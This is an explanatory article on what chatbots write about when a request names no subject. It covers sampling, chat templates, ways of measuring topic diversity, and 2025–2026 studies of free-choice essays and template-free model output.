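# Default and user-specified topics in chatbot outputs: what models write about when no subject is given

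## What does it mean for a chatbot to choose its own topic?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Most requests tell the model what to write about, so the answer has a user-specified topic. When a request names no subject, as in "write a story" or "write about anything you want", the subject the model writes about is its default topic. Most research on default topics dates from 2025 and 2026.

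Suppose a thousand people each open a new conversation and type "write a story". One of them gets a story about Elias, who has kept a lighthouse for forty years and climbs two hundred and twelve steps every night to tend a captured nebula. (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote this one.) It is a good answer, but many of the other 999 people get a lighthouse too. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found one in just over half of 20,000 stories from four models.

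None of the thousand people can see this repetition, because each reads only one story, and a single story about a lighthouse is unremarkable. Even someone who asked twice, in separate conversations, would get two lighthouse stories only about one time in four at that rate. The model ordinarily has no record in a new conversation of what it wrote for other people, so it can't deliberately avoid those topics. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, point out that ordinary users typically make one-off requests, which count as successful once they yield one satisfactory response. The repetition becomes visible only when somebody collects many answers to the same request and compares them.

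A chatbot chooses its own topic when a request leaves the subject open and the response has one. The word "choose" need not imply wishes or experience. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses "preference" in the same limited sense, to mean only a disposition to pick one thing over another, and takes no position on whether models feel anything.

### How a model arrives at a subject

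Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn language models into assistants, gives the probability of a whole text as a product over its tokens:

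P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each factor in the formula is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The formula has no separate term for the subject, which develops as the model samples tokens. For example, once the model has written "lighthouse", words like "lamp" and "storm" become likely.

Because the draw is random, the same request can produce different stories. How much they differ depends partly on temperature, a number t that changes the probabilities before each draw. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the rule, which is to raise every probability to the power 1/t and then rescale the results so that they add up to one. In an invented example, the next word is "lighthouse" with probability 0.6, "library" with 0.3 and "market" with 0.1. At t = 1 these probabilities stay the same. At t = 0.5 they become about 0.78,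 0.20 and 0.02, so the most likely word is chosen more often. At t = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

Raising the temperature reduces repetition less than the setting's usual description suggests. Most documentation describes temperature as a dial between precision and creativity, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*. But if the odds favour one opening by 99 to 1, a temperature of 1.5 only cuts them to about 21 to 1. The same setting also makes unlikely words more probable in the rest of the text, including where only one word makes sense. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both effects. In its test, 990 ideas from a language model fell into 22 categories at a temperature of 1.0 and 23 at 1.5, while 990 ideas from people fell into 28. At 2.0, the model's output was often too garbled to sort.

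Nobody outside Anthropic can change the temperature setting on some of its recent models. In *temperature*, an October 2026 reference entry on the programming site Real Python, Pozo Ramos notes that Anthropic's developer interface rejects any value other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's own reference, those models also don't accept top-p or top-k, two settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens.

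### Base models, assistants and the chat template

The odds come from training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This model continues text rather than answering users. Lambert gives the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties, much as scraped web text might. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, answers in two sentences and stops. The difference comes from post-training, which is further training on example answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on rewards for answers that a program can check.

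Software wraps each message typed into a chatbot in a chat template, hidden formatting that marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. It often adds a system message in front, with instructions from the developer that the user never sees. The wrapped text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Even a request as short as "Write a story" therefore reaches the model in the same format as the examples in post-training.

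The chat template around a user's message can affect the subject a model chooses. For *The Price of Format* (2025), Yun, An and colleagues sent a model the instruction "Please generate a random news" and collected 1,024 headlines with the template and 1,024 without it. The headlines were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but spread over sports, health, politics and other fields without it. Across five models and three open-ended tasks (news, travel and books), output was more varied without the template in 12 of 15 comparisons. The exceptions were Tulu-3-8B on travel and Qwen2.5-7B on news and books, where it was more varied with the template. Replacing the template's special markers with the plain words "user" and "assistant" recovered only part of the variety. All five are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are better evidence that a template can narrow the choice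 of subject than of how much it does so in current chatbots.

Some evidence suggests that an assistant's subject is settled before the first word of its answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave a base model and its post-trained counterpart open requests in eight areas, from sports to philosophers, and drew fifty answers to each. One request was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". In all eight areas, the post-trained model's answers were concentrated on fewer subjects. This doesn't show when the subject was chosen, so they also forced some answers to begin with the words "Haggis is", either after the open request or after a request to describe haggis. The post-trained model was less certain of its next words after the open request, as one would expect if it had already settled on another food. The base model was less certain after the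 request to describe haggis. The prompts were simple, and the work relied heavily on Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also distinguish uncertainty over the next token from uncertainty over the topic. An assistant could phrase every answer differently and still write about pizza each time.

### A ladder of requests

Requests differ in how much they leave open. It helps to arrange them by what the model still has to supply.

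| Request | Example | What the model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | "Actually," | Everything, including what kind of text this is |
| Free choice | "Write about anything you want" | Form, subject, tone, length |
| Form only | "Write a story" | Subject, characters, setting, events, tone |
| Form and subject | "Write a story about a strike" | Which strike, where and when, whose side the story follows, how it ends |
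| Detailed brief | "Write 600 words about a dock strike in 1911, told by a docker's daughter, ending on the day the men go back" | Names, incidents, wording |

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, wrote 36 short openings with no subject in them, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." When they sent such an opening through a normal chat template, the assistant often asked what the user wanted to think about, so they removed the template and let the models continue the text. Their results therefore describe what the models write outside ordinary use, and even then the wording of the opening affected the subject. Openings in the style of "This article presents," led to more text about medicine and biology, while mathematics and programming consistently ranked among the most common subjects under three other styles.

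A prompt that leaves the topic open can still hint at what to write. Wang and colleagues let models write about anything, in any format and style, but told them they had some "free time". A person told this might well write something more leisurely than usual, and a model trained on people's writing might do the same.

When a user names a subject, the model's defaults still settle many smaller choices, such as which image to use. Kwon and Zou also had fourteen models write a metaphor about time, fifty times each. With the chat template, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to mirrors, architects, currency and shadows.

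Naming a subject lets researchers hold it constant while they vary something else. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) does this with 90 topics, such as gardening and erosion. Each topic appears in five phrasings, and each phrasing is used once to request a story and once to request an explanation, for a total of 900 prompts. Any difference between the story about erosion and the explanation of erosion then comes from the form.

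Even a long prompt leaves some things unstated. Yang and colleagues call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Their example is a travel assistant whose instructions cover tone and budget but don't mention visas. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini on 60 plausible requirements across three business tasks, leaving out half of a task's requirements at a time. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on formatting (70.7%) and much worse on requirements that apply only in certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather (22.9%).

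So a default can be a good guess when the user has a right answer in mind and would recognise it, as a developer who forgot to mention visas would. But a person who asks a model to "write a story" may have no subject in mind, and then there is nothing for the model to guess correctly.

### Topic, theme, tone, setting and wording

Readers can disagree about how alike a set of stories is because they may be comparing different features, such as theme, topic, tone or wording. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) includes two example stories in its instructions to the labelling model. In one, a crew on a week-long voyage from Europe to the Americas quarrels about ration packages. In the other, astronauts on the long flight to Mars share limited resources and become closer friends. Both stories are about how being cut off from the world on a journey affects people's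 relationships. This is their theme, meaning the general idea or problem. Their settings, events and outcomes differ. The topic is what a user would most likely have named in a request, which here is a sea voyage in one story and a flight to Mars in the other. Tone is the manner of telling, such as solemn or comic. Wording is the actual words used, including the characters' names.

The 400 free-choice essays that Wang and colleagues collected from 20 models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, look almost uniform when sorted by tone but fairly scattered when sorted by theme. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 336 of them (84%) "contemplative" in tone. The most common theme, memory, accounted for only 38 essays, followed by attention with 28. Broader theme labels would make the essays look less scattered, since silence, stillness and presence were also popular and a strict reader might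 count those as one theme.

Other studies measure a single layer. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) tracks the kinds of places where stories are set, in English and German, across ten successive sections of each story. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) counts characters' names in 44,782 stories from 20 models. A finding about one layer doesn't carry over to another, so banning the name Elias, for example, might not reduce the number of stories set in lighthouses.

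Variety within one answer is also different from variety across answers. A single essay may move from memory to tides to bread and still resemble every other essay the model writes. An individual reader notices the variety within an answer, whereas a default topic repeats across separate conversations. Asking for ten story ideas in one message is a different test from asking for one idea in ten new conversations, because in the single message the model has its earlier ideas in context and can avoid them.

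Within-prompt diversity is the variety among many answers to the same request, while between-prompt diversity is the variety that arises because the requests differ. If a thousand people ask for stories about a thousand subjects, the results will look varied even if the model's defaults are narrow, because the users chose the subjects.

### Narrow, or unwanted?

Discussions of default topics tend to conflate whether the defaults are narrow with whether they are what users want. A narrow default might please nearly everyone, since a parent who needs a gentle bedtime story may be glad of one about a lighthouse keeper and not mind that other families get one too. If a model's defaults were broad because they included the Fortran and multiple-choice exam questions that turn up in Kwon and Zou's samples, they might please hardly anyone.

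They also call for different evidence. To measure narrowness, researchers have to count topics across many answers to the same request and compare the result with a baseline. Wang and colleagues had no human baseline, so we can't tell from their 84% whether people with free time and a blank page would be any less contemplative. To find out whether a reader was pleased, researchers need to know what people had in mind when they typed the request, how they reacted to the answer, or at least which subjects they pick when they do name one.

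## How is the diversity of topics measured?

Researchers measure topic diversity by collecting many answers from a model, giving each one a topic label, and reducing the list of labels to a number. They have several defensible choices at every step, and these choices can change the number by a factor of three even when the model stays the same.

### Collecting the answers

Researchers usually send one request many times, each time in a new conversation and at a fixed temperature. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 15 models this way. The wording of a request can affect the result, so other researchers vary it. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked for solutions to climate change in 64 phrasings, 50 times each. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language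 Models are Lazy Poets*, had models write the prompts as well as the poems, and the 70,680 prompts produced 1.1 million poems.

In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel collected one output for each of many different inputs, so their scores partly reflect differences between the prompts. The scores are useful for comparing models' language in general, but they can't show how often repeating a single request leads to the same subject.

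Researchers must also decide which outputs to count. Kwon and Zou's models wrote without a chat template and sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase, so the researchers cut those texts where the repetition began. They also dropped the 3.8% of their 256,000 samples for which the labelling model returned "unknown" or failed.

### Giving each answer a label

A person who reads the answers can notice things nobody thought to look for. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the start of a very short Kafka story, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and collected 100 continuations. The policeman sends the man to the second left in 50 of them and to the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. A topic label such as "asking for directions" would fit most of the 100 but wouldn't show these repetitions.

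Large numbers of texts are hard to classify by reading them. Kwon and Zou labelled about 100 by hand and found the work costly and not reliable enough, because the texts covered so many subjects. Keyword-extraction software did badly on mathematical proofs and program code. They settled on a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which gave every text a broad category, such as mathematics, and a narrower subcategory, such as topology. They gave the model examples of categories but no fixed list.

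As a check on GPT-OSS-120B's labels, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 32,768 of the same texts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with Claude on the category of 75.0% of texts and with Gemini on 71.7%, while Claude and Gemini agreed on 71.5%. All three gave the same category to 63.3%. These figures count near-synonyms such as "sport" and "sports" as matches; otherwise, agreement was about three percentage points lower. Most disagreements were between medicine and biology or between computer science and mathematics, where either label can be reasonable. The most common categories were much the same for all three labellers, so a ranking of the leading topics is fairly reliable, though the exact share of biology is less so. The three models could also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels are accurate.

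Topic modelling groups similar texts without predefined labels. The older method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words, and infers both from which words occur together. In standard LDA, the researcher sets the number of topics in advance, so that number can't be a finding about the chatbot.

BERTopic, a newer method, uses a model called an encoder to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. BERTopic compresses the embeddings to fewer dimensions and looks for dense clusters. The number of topics depends on the data and on settings such as the minimum cluster size. BERTopic treats texts outside every cluster as outliers.

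Outliers can be a large part of a collection. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) reports 19 topics and 0.9% outliers for 6,960 sections of model-written life stories. The same steps applied to 1,117 documents of human conversation gave 13 topics and 47.5% outliers. Every life story followed the same 24 sections, so the comparison doesn't show that people are more varied. But a researcher who counted only the clusters would find fewer topics in the conversations after discarding nearly half of the documents, perhaps the most unusual ones.

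Some researchers combine automated and manual methods. Peter and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to extract keywords from 105,600 answers about climate change, clustered a random 12,000 of the keywords, and then corrected and named the clusters by hand. Software assigned each of the remaining 83,568 keywords to a topic based on the most similar keywords already sorted. This produced 48 topics, with an accuracy of 89% in a manual check.

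Another method checks only whether answers are equivalent, without naming their topics. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a small model compares each answer with all the earlier ones and groups equivalent answers into classes. The "distinct score" is the number of classes divided by the number of answers.

### From labels to a number

*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) found about 80 measures of diversity, under more than 100 names, in 188 papers. Ecologists also had many competing measures of species diversity, but they have largely converged on a family called Hill numbers, and the same formulas work for topics.

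Suppose a model writes 100 stories. Fifty take place in a lighthouse, 20 in a village, 10 in a library, and the other 20 each in a different place. The share of stories with setting i is pᵢ, so the lighthouse has p = 0.5 and each setting that appears only once has p = 0.01.

| Measure | Formula | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | S | 23 | Settings that appeared at least once |
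| Share of the commonest topic | max pᵢ | 0.50 | How often a user gets the favourite |
| Shannon entropy | H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 1.82 | How unpredictable the next setting is |
| Simpson's index | Σ pᵢ² | 0.302 | Chance that two random draws share a setting |
| Effective number, by entropy | exp(H) | 6.2 | Equally common settings with the same entropy |
| Effective number, by Simpson | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 3.3 | Equally common settings with the same chance of a match |

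The number of topics and the two effective numbers all belong to the Hill family, whose general formula is

N_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q determines how much rare topics matter. At q = 0 every topic counts equally, so the result is 23. At q = 1 the formula divides by zero, but its limit there is exp(H), which is 6.2. At q = 2 the result is 3.3. As q grows without limit, only the most common topic matters and the result approaches 1/0.5, or 2.

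The three results differ because each measure gives a different weight to the 20 settings that appear only once. These make up a fifth of the stories but 20 of the 23 settings. They contribute 0.92 of the entropy of 1.82, about half, because entropy gives a rare topic more weight than its share of the stories. They contribute only 0.002 of the Simpson's index of 0.302.

The best measure depends on what someone wants to know. An editor who plans to read all 100 stories and keep the oddest has 23 settings to pick from. Two users who want to know how likely they are to get the same setting can use Simpson's index, which is about 30%. The entropy-based number lies between these two measures. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, chose it because it balances common and rare items.

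Effective numbers are easier to compare than raw entropy. If a second model were just as concentrated but used 23 entirely different settings, pooling equal batches from the two would double the effective number, from 6.2 to 12.3. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* calls this the replication principle. The entropy would rise only from 1.82 to 2.51, which looks like a much smaller change. Raw entropy is still useful for other purposes, such as splitting total variety into the parts that come from users and from models.

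A single effective number can also hide the shape of the distribution. Claude Fable 5 labelled the metaphors for time in Schaeffer and colleagues' 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, yet the effective number by entropy was 6.23, almost the same as in the lighthouse example. The number was this high because 132 answers offered several metaphors. The 750 answers contained 1,229 comparisons, and only 49% of those were to rivers. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted only the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number fell to 1.86.

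An effective number of 1.86 can come from two topics of similar size or from one dominant topic with a scattering of others. In the 750 answers, it came from one dominant image with a scattering of others. Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the paper under re-examination, had described two clusters of time metaphors, rivers and weavers, but weavers appeared in only 13.6% of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore report the share of the most common topic next to the effective number.

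"Effective number of topics" can also refer to the mixture of topics within a single sentence, as it does in *GRAB* (2025), a benchmark built on financial documents. A low value there means that the software confidently assigned the sentence to one topic, not that the whole collection lacks variety.

### How the sample and the labels change the result

The 100 stories can show how sensitive each measure is. Every row below changes one thing about the sample or the labels.

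| Change | Number of settings | By entropy | By Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 stories in the same proportions, with 200 one-off settings | 203 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Finer labels: 25 island lighthouses and 25 mainland ones | 24 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| Coarser labels: lighthouses and ten one-off harbours and beaches become "coast" | 13 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Inconsistent labels: five lighthouse stories each get a label of their own, such as "beacon" | 28 | 7.9 | 3.9 |

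The number of settings found grows with the number of stories, because a small sample misses rare settings. A setting that a model uses once in a hundred stories has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 100 and a 61% chance of being absent from a batch of 50. Ten stories drawn at random from the original 100 would contain between four and five settings on average, so the same model would have a distinct score of about 0.46 for ten stories and 0.23 for a hundred. Simpson's version hardly changes with sample size in the table, but it depends heavily on whether the lighthouses count as one setting or two.

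Drawing the same number of answers from every model doesn't fully solve the problem. Wright and colleagues point out that a given number of samples may capture nearly everything a narrow model produces while missing much of what a broad one does, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. They therefore estimate coverage, the share of a model's total output that belongs to types already in the sample:

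coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) · (n−1)f₁ / ((n−1)f₁ + 2f₂)

Here n is the sample size, f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once, and f₂ is the number that appear exactly twice. In the lighthouse example, f₁ is 20 and f₂ is 0, so coverage is 0.80, and the next story has roughly a one in five chance of having a setting not yet seen. To compare models, Wright and colleagues remove items at random from each sample until all the samples have the same coverage, a procedure called rarefaction.

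No similar correction exists for the choice between coarse and fine labels, because neither is wrong. Two studies can be compared only if their labels are about equally broad, and a figure such as "23 topics" means little without the list of labels.

### Comparing two sets of topics

Two models can have the same effective number and write about different things. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two topic distributions P and Q are. It uses their average, M, in which each topic's share is halfway between its shares in P and Q:

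JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no topic in common. Suppose a second model swapped the first model's counts for the village and the lighthouse, setting 50 stories in a village and 20 in a lighthouse. The two models would have the same effective numbers, but the divergence between them would be about 0.10.

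Rare topics can inflate the divergence. If two batches of 100 stories from one model each contain 50 lighthouses, 20 villages, 10 libraries and 20 one-off settings that don't appear in the other batch, their divergence is 0.20, even though the model hasn't changed. Comparing models therefore requires an estimate of how much the divergence varies by chance or with the choice of prompts. Kwon and Zou estimated this by repeatedly splitting their 36 openings into random halves and comparing the topics that each half produced, within each family of models. The average divergence was 0.064. The divergence between the two sizes of GPT-OSS was about 0.06, so it is hard to say that their topics differ.

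### Measuring similarity without labels

Researchers often compare the texts directly, without labels, by computing the similarity of every pair of answers and taking the mean. If the similarity were 1 for two stories with the same setting and 0 otherwise, the mean would be Simpson's index again, apart from a small correction for not pairing a story with itself. In practice, researchers usually compute similarity from the texts' words or from embeddings.

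Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. It can be low even when the texts have the same topic and nearly the same first line. Matthews and Hamilton print two haiku about prison from different models, which begin "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". If words like "the" and "in" are left out, the poems share three of 19 distinct words, a similarity of 0.16. Haiku on the same subject in their collection also average 0.16, the highest average of the 15 poetic forms.

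Embeddings can register a paraphrase that shares no words. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embedding vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, but typical values depend heavily on the encoder. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found that random pairs of Reddit comments had a mean cosine of 0.92 with the DeBERTa encoder, 0.52 with BGE and 0.11 with mpnet.

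An embedding also reflects more than the topic. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so that only the length differed. With DeBERTa, the mean cosine rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, and with BGE it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no trend. The explanation lies in the arithmetic of the mean. If every embedding has length 1 and s is the sum of all n of them, then

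mean cosine = (|s|² − n) / (n(n−1))

Anything the embeddings have in common makes s longer, which raises the mean. With DeBERTa and BGE, the embeddings of longer comments lie closer to a direction that all the embeddings share.

This effect had produced a false finding in an earlier study by Liu, which reported that conservatives' comments in one Reddit forum had become more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments in another had changed far less. To test that finding, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any connection to topic, author or date. The substitute comments reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

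*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that length does not systematically predict embedding diversity across 15 tasks. For example, answers to two sets of questions averaged 137 and 142 words but had diversity scores of 0.128 and 0.262. This is weaker evidence than the shortened comments, because the tasks differ in subject as well as length, but it suggests that length does not always outweigh other influences on the score. Length can also distort word-based measures. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) notes that longer texts reuse more of their vocabulary and so look less diverse. Distortion is most likely when one group of answers is consistently longer, as may happen if a detailed brief draws longer stories than "write a story" does.

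Style and source can interfere in the same way. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) shows that when software clusters US senators' tweets together with summaries of bills, many clusters contain mostly tweets or mostly bills, instead of mixing the two around a subject such as immigration. In a similar test with bills and newspaper articles, the researchers removed from the embeddings the information that a simple classifier could use to identify the source. With one encoder, the share of texts that matched the main subject of their cluster rose from 35% to 51%. A pool of stories from several models could have the same problem if each model has a recognisable style.

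Two answers to the same request can be similar without repeating an idea, because they share a language, format and subject. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect using answers collected for *Artificial Hivemind*. Answers to different requests had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* had used as a sign of convergence. Pairs of answers to the same request that weren't selected for expressing different ideas exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity does reflect repetition. A shared house style explained almost none of the similarity between answers to different requests, but determining whether it makes answers to the same request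 more similar would require human answers for comparison.

The mean of all pairs has a further drawback, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, set out to fix. With two equally common and completely different topics, the mean dissimilarity is 0.5. With four it is 0.75 and with eight 0.875, so each doubling adds less. The Vendi score is an effective number for similarities. It puts the similarity of every pair of n texts in a table K, divides the table by n, and takes the eigenvalues λᵢ of the result. These are numbers that add up to 1 and show how many independent directions the texts spread over. The score is then

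VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1+s)/2 and (1−s)/2. The Vendi Score ranges from 1 for identical texts to 2 for texts with nothing in common. At a similarity of 0.7, typical of two different ideas in answer to one request, the score is about 1.5. Like Hill numbers, the score has versions of different orders. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends small orders for detecting rare items and the infinite order for detecting duplicates.

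The quality of the Vendi score depends on the similarities in the table. In Liu and Shu's tests, the score behaved much like mean cosine similarity computed after subtracting the average embedding, and that measure still depended on length. To count topics, the Vendi score needs a similarity measure that compares only topics. The simplest one assigns 1 to texts with the same label and 0 to all others. With this measure, the Vendi score of the 100 stories is 6.2, the same as exp(H).

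## What do models write about when nothing is specified?

Two studies from 2026 gave models almost complete freedom over their subject. Kwon and Zou got texts on everything from archaeology to fashion, with large differences between model families. Wang and colleagues got essays so similar in mood that the label "contemplative" covers five out of six. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in what each team asked for and what it counted.

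### Text without a chat template

Kwon and Zou tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They avoided commercial services because a provider may add a hidden system message or alter the output. The models belong to four families: GPT-OSS from OpenAI, Llama from Meta, and DeepSeek and Qwen from China. For each sample, the researchers randomly picked one of their 36 openings that named no subject, such as "Shall we explore something?" or a lone question mark. The model continued it for up to 4,096 tokens without a chat template. Each model wrote 16,000 samples, for a total of 256,000.

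The 123 label categories with at least 50 samples each covered 98.6% of the texts. They included law, cooking, sports, agriculture and military matters. Because the number of such categories grows with the size of the collection, the shares of the leading subjects are a better measure of what a model tends to write about.

| Family | Models | Programming and mathematics | Other notable subjects | Programming texts rated advanced or expert |
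|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | 51.7% (27.1% and 24.6%) | Almost no law or religion | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 19.9% | Religion (4.6%) | 56.4% |
| Qwen | 7 | 22.7% | Multiple-choice exam questions | 35.7% |
| Llama | 5 | Lowest of the four | Literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%), philosophy (6.7%) | 27.6% |

GPT-OSS's output is by far the most concentrated in a few subjects. Its two most common subjects make up so much of its output that its effective number of topics, by Simpson's index, is at most 7.5, however many other subjects appear. One sample works through what may be a USA Computing Olympiad problem, considering different approaches and then drafting an implementation plan. Both GPT-OSS models are reasoning models, and the sample reads like the working such models write before an answer.

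The model families also differ within a subject. Under programming, GPT-OSS wrote mostly about algorithms, Llama and Qwen about Python, and DeepSeek about Fortran, a language from the 1950s. In mathematics, GPT-OSS favoured number theory, while the other three favoured algebra, often at the level of basic arithmetic or polynomials. Claude 4.5 Opus rated the difficulty of these texts. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them instead, the gaps between families were smaller, but GPT-OSS's texts were still the most advanced.

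A simple classifier identified the model family that produced a single text 80.4% of the time, and the exact model 49.6% of the time. It used embeddings, which reflect style as well as subject, so it might be less accurate with topic alone. Models within the other three families had similar mixtures of subjects, but DeepSeek's two models didn't, so the DeepSeek average may not describe either of them well.

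These differences surprised the researchers, who had expected similar mixtures of subjects because all the models are broadly competent at mathematics and programming, according to *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a post from Together AI, where Kwon and Zou work. Kwon and Zou conclude that what a model tends to write about is a poor guide to what it does well. Their example is law, which accounts for less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's texts, the lowest share of any family, although GPT-OSS doesn't necessarily do worse on legal benchmarks. They report no benchmark scores, so the example is plausible but untested. The general point is still easy to accept, since a legal question supplies a subject the model would rarely raise by itself.

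The percentages also depend on the mix of openings, which came in six styles with six openings each. If more of the openings had sounded like research papers, medicine and biology would have ranked higher.

These models had already been through post-training, which changes their parameters, and removing the template does not undo those changes. Together AI therefore overstates the effect of removing it when it describes this output as a glimpse of what a model has learned "before alignment and prompting take over".

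In 6.8% of samples, the model repeated a phrase of at least ten characters five or more times in a row, and it almost always continued until it ran out of tokens. The rate ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Over a quarter of the repetitive samples from Qwen and GPT-OSS contained polite phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to", which sound like an assistant closing a conversation. GPT-OSS also often repeated the marks that open and close a block of code, and one Llama sample repeated links to a real person's Facebook and Instagram accounts.

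### Free essays from chat assistants

Wang and colleagues had 20 chat models from ten providers write 20 essays each, with a free choice of topic, format and style. They report that the request mentioned "free time", but the essay prompt they print doesn't include the phrase, which appears only in the prompt for a separate experiment with tools. If they used the essay prompt as printed, the phrase can't explain the essays' mood.

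The 336 contemplative essays far outnumbered the whimsical (19) and lyrical (17) ones. Informational or instructive writing was rare, although chatbots mostly explain things in ordinary use.

The subjects varied much more than the tone. The two most common, memory and attention, had only 38 and 28 essays, and other essays were about imperfection, uncertainty or aimlessness. Counting each essay only under its main theme, two essays drawn at random share a theme at most 7% of the time, but they share a tone about 71% of the time. The effective number (the inverse of Simpson's index) is therefore at least 14 for themes and about 1.4 for tones.

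The labelling doesn't seem to have created this gap between themes and tones. Wang and colleagues merged near-duplicate themes but not tones, which should have made the themes look more concentrated relative to the tones. However, there are fewer common words for tone than for theme, so essays by people would probably show some gap too. "Contemplative" is broad enough to fit most personal essays. Llama 3.3 70B, which labelled the essays, had also written 20 of them.

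Someone who reads several of these essays could reasonably complain that they are all the same, even though their topics are fairly varied. An essay about memory and an essay about imperfection can both be quiet first-person reflections that find meaning in something small. Asking for a different topic may not help much if the tone is what bothers the reader.

### Why the two results differ

The two teams used different kinds of labels. Under Kwon and Zou's broad categories, essays about memory, attention and stillness might all count as philosophy or psychology, so the 400 essays could look far more alike in topic than they do now. Nobody labelled the tone of the 256,000 samples, and it isn't obvious how to label tone in code such as a Fortran program.

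The prompts also asked for different things. A model that continues "Evidence indicates that" without a chat template can produce any kind of document, including an exam paper or a web page. To an assistant, "Write about anything you want" is a request for a piece of writing. The open format allows code, but few people would respond to that request with code.

An assistant needs some form of permission before it will choose a subject. When it receives one of Kwon and Zou's openings in a chat template, it often asks what the user wants, so there is no topic to count.

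Variety also depends on the number of prompts. All 400 essays answered the same prompt, so their variety is all within-prompt diversity. The 36 openings add between-prompt diversity because they steer the text in different directions before the model writes anything.

Differences between the models can't be the whole explanation, because both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. If GPT-OSS-120B writes about programming and mathematics half the time without a template but about memory and silence when asked for an essay, the difference must come from the request. Wang and colleagues report tone and theme only for all 20 models together, so their published totals don't show whether GPT-OSS-120B follows this pattern. They have released the models' responses, however, and reading 20 essays from each of the three models would be a quick check.

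### What models do when they have tools

When the models had more to do, their choices were less uniform than their essays. Wang and colleagues also put each model in an empty computing environment with a command line, web search and a tool for opening web pages. They told the model that it had some free time and could do whatever it liked, for up to ten turns. They ran 20 sessions with each model.

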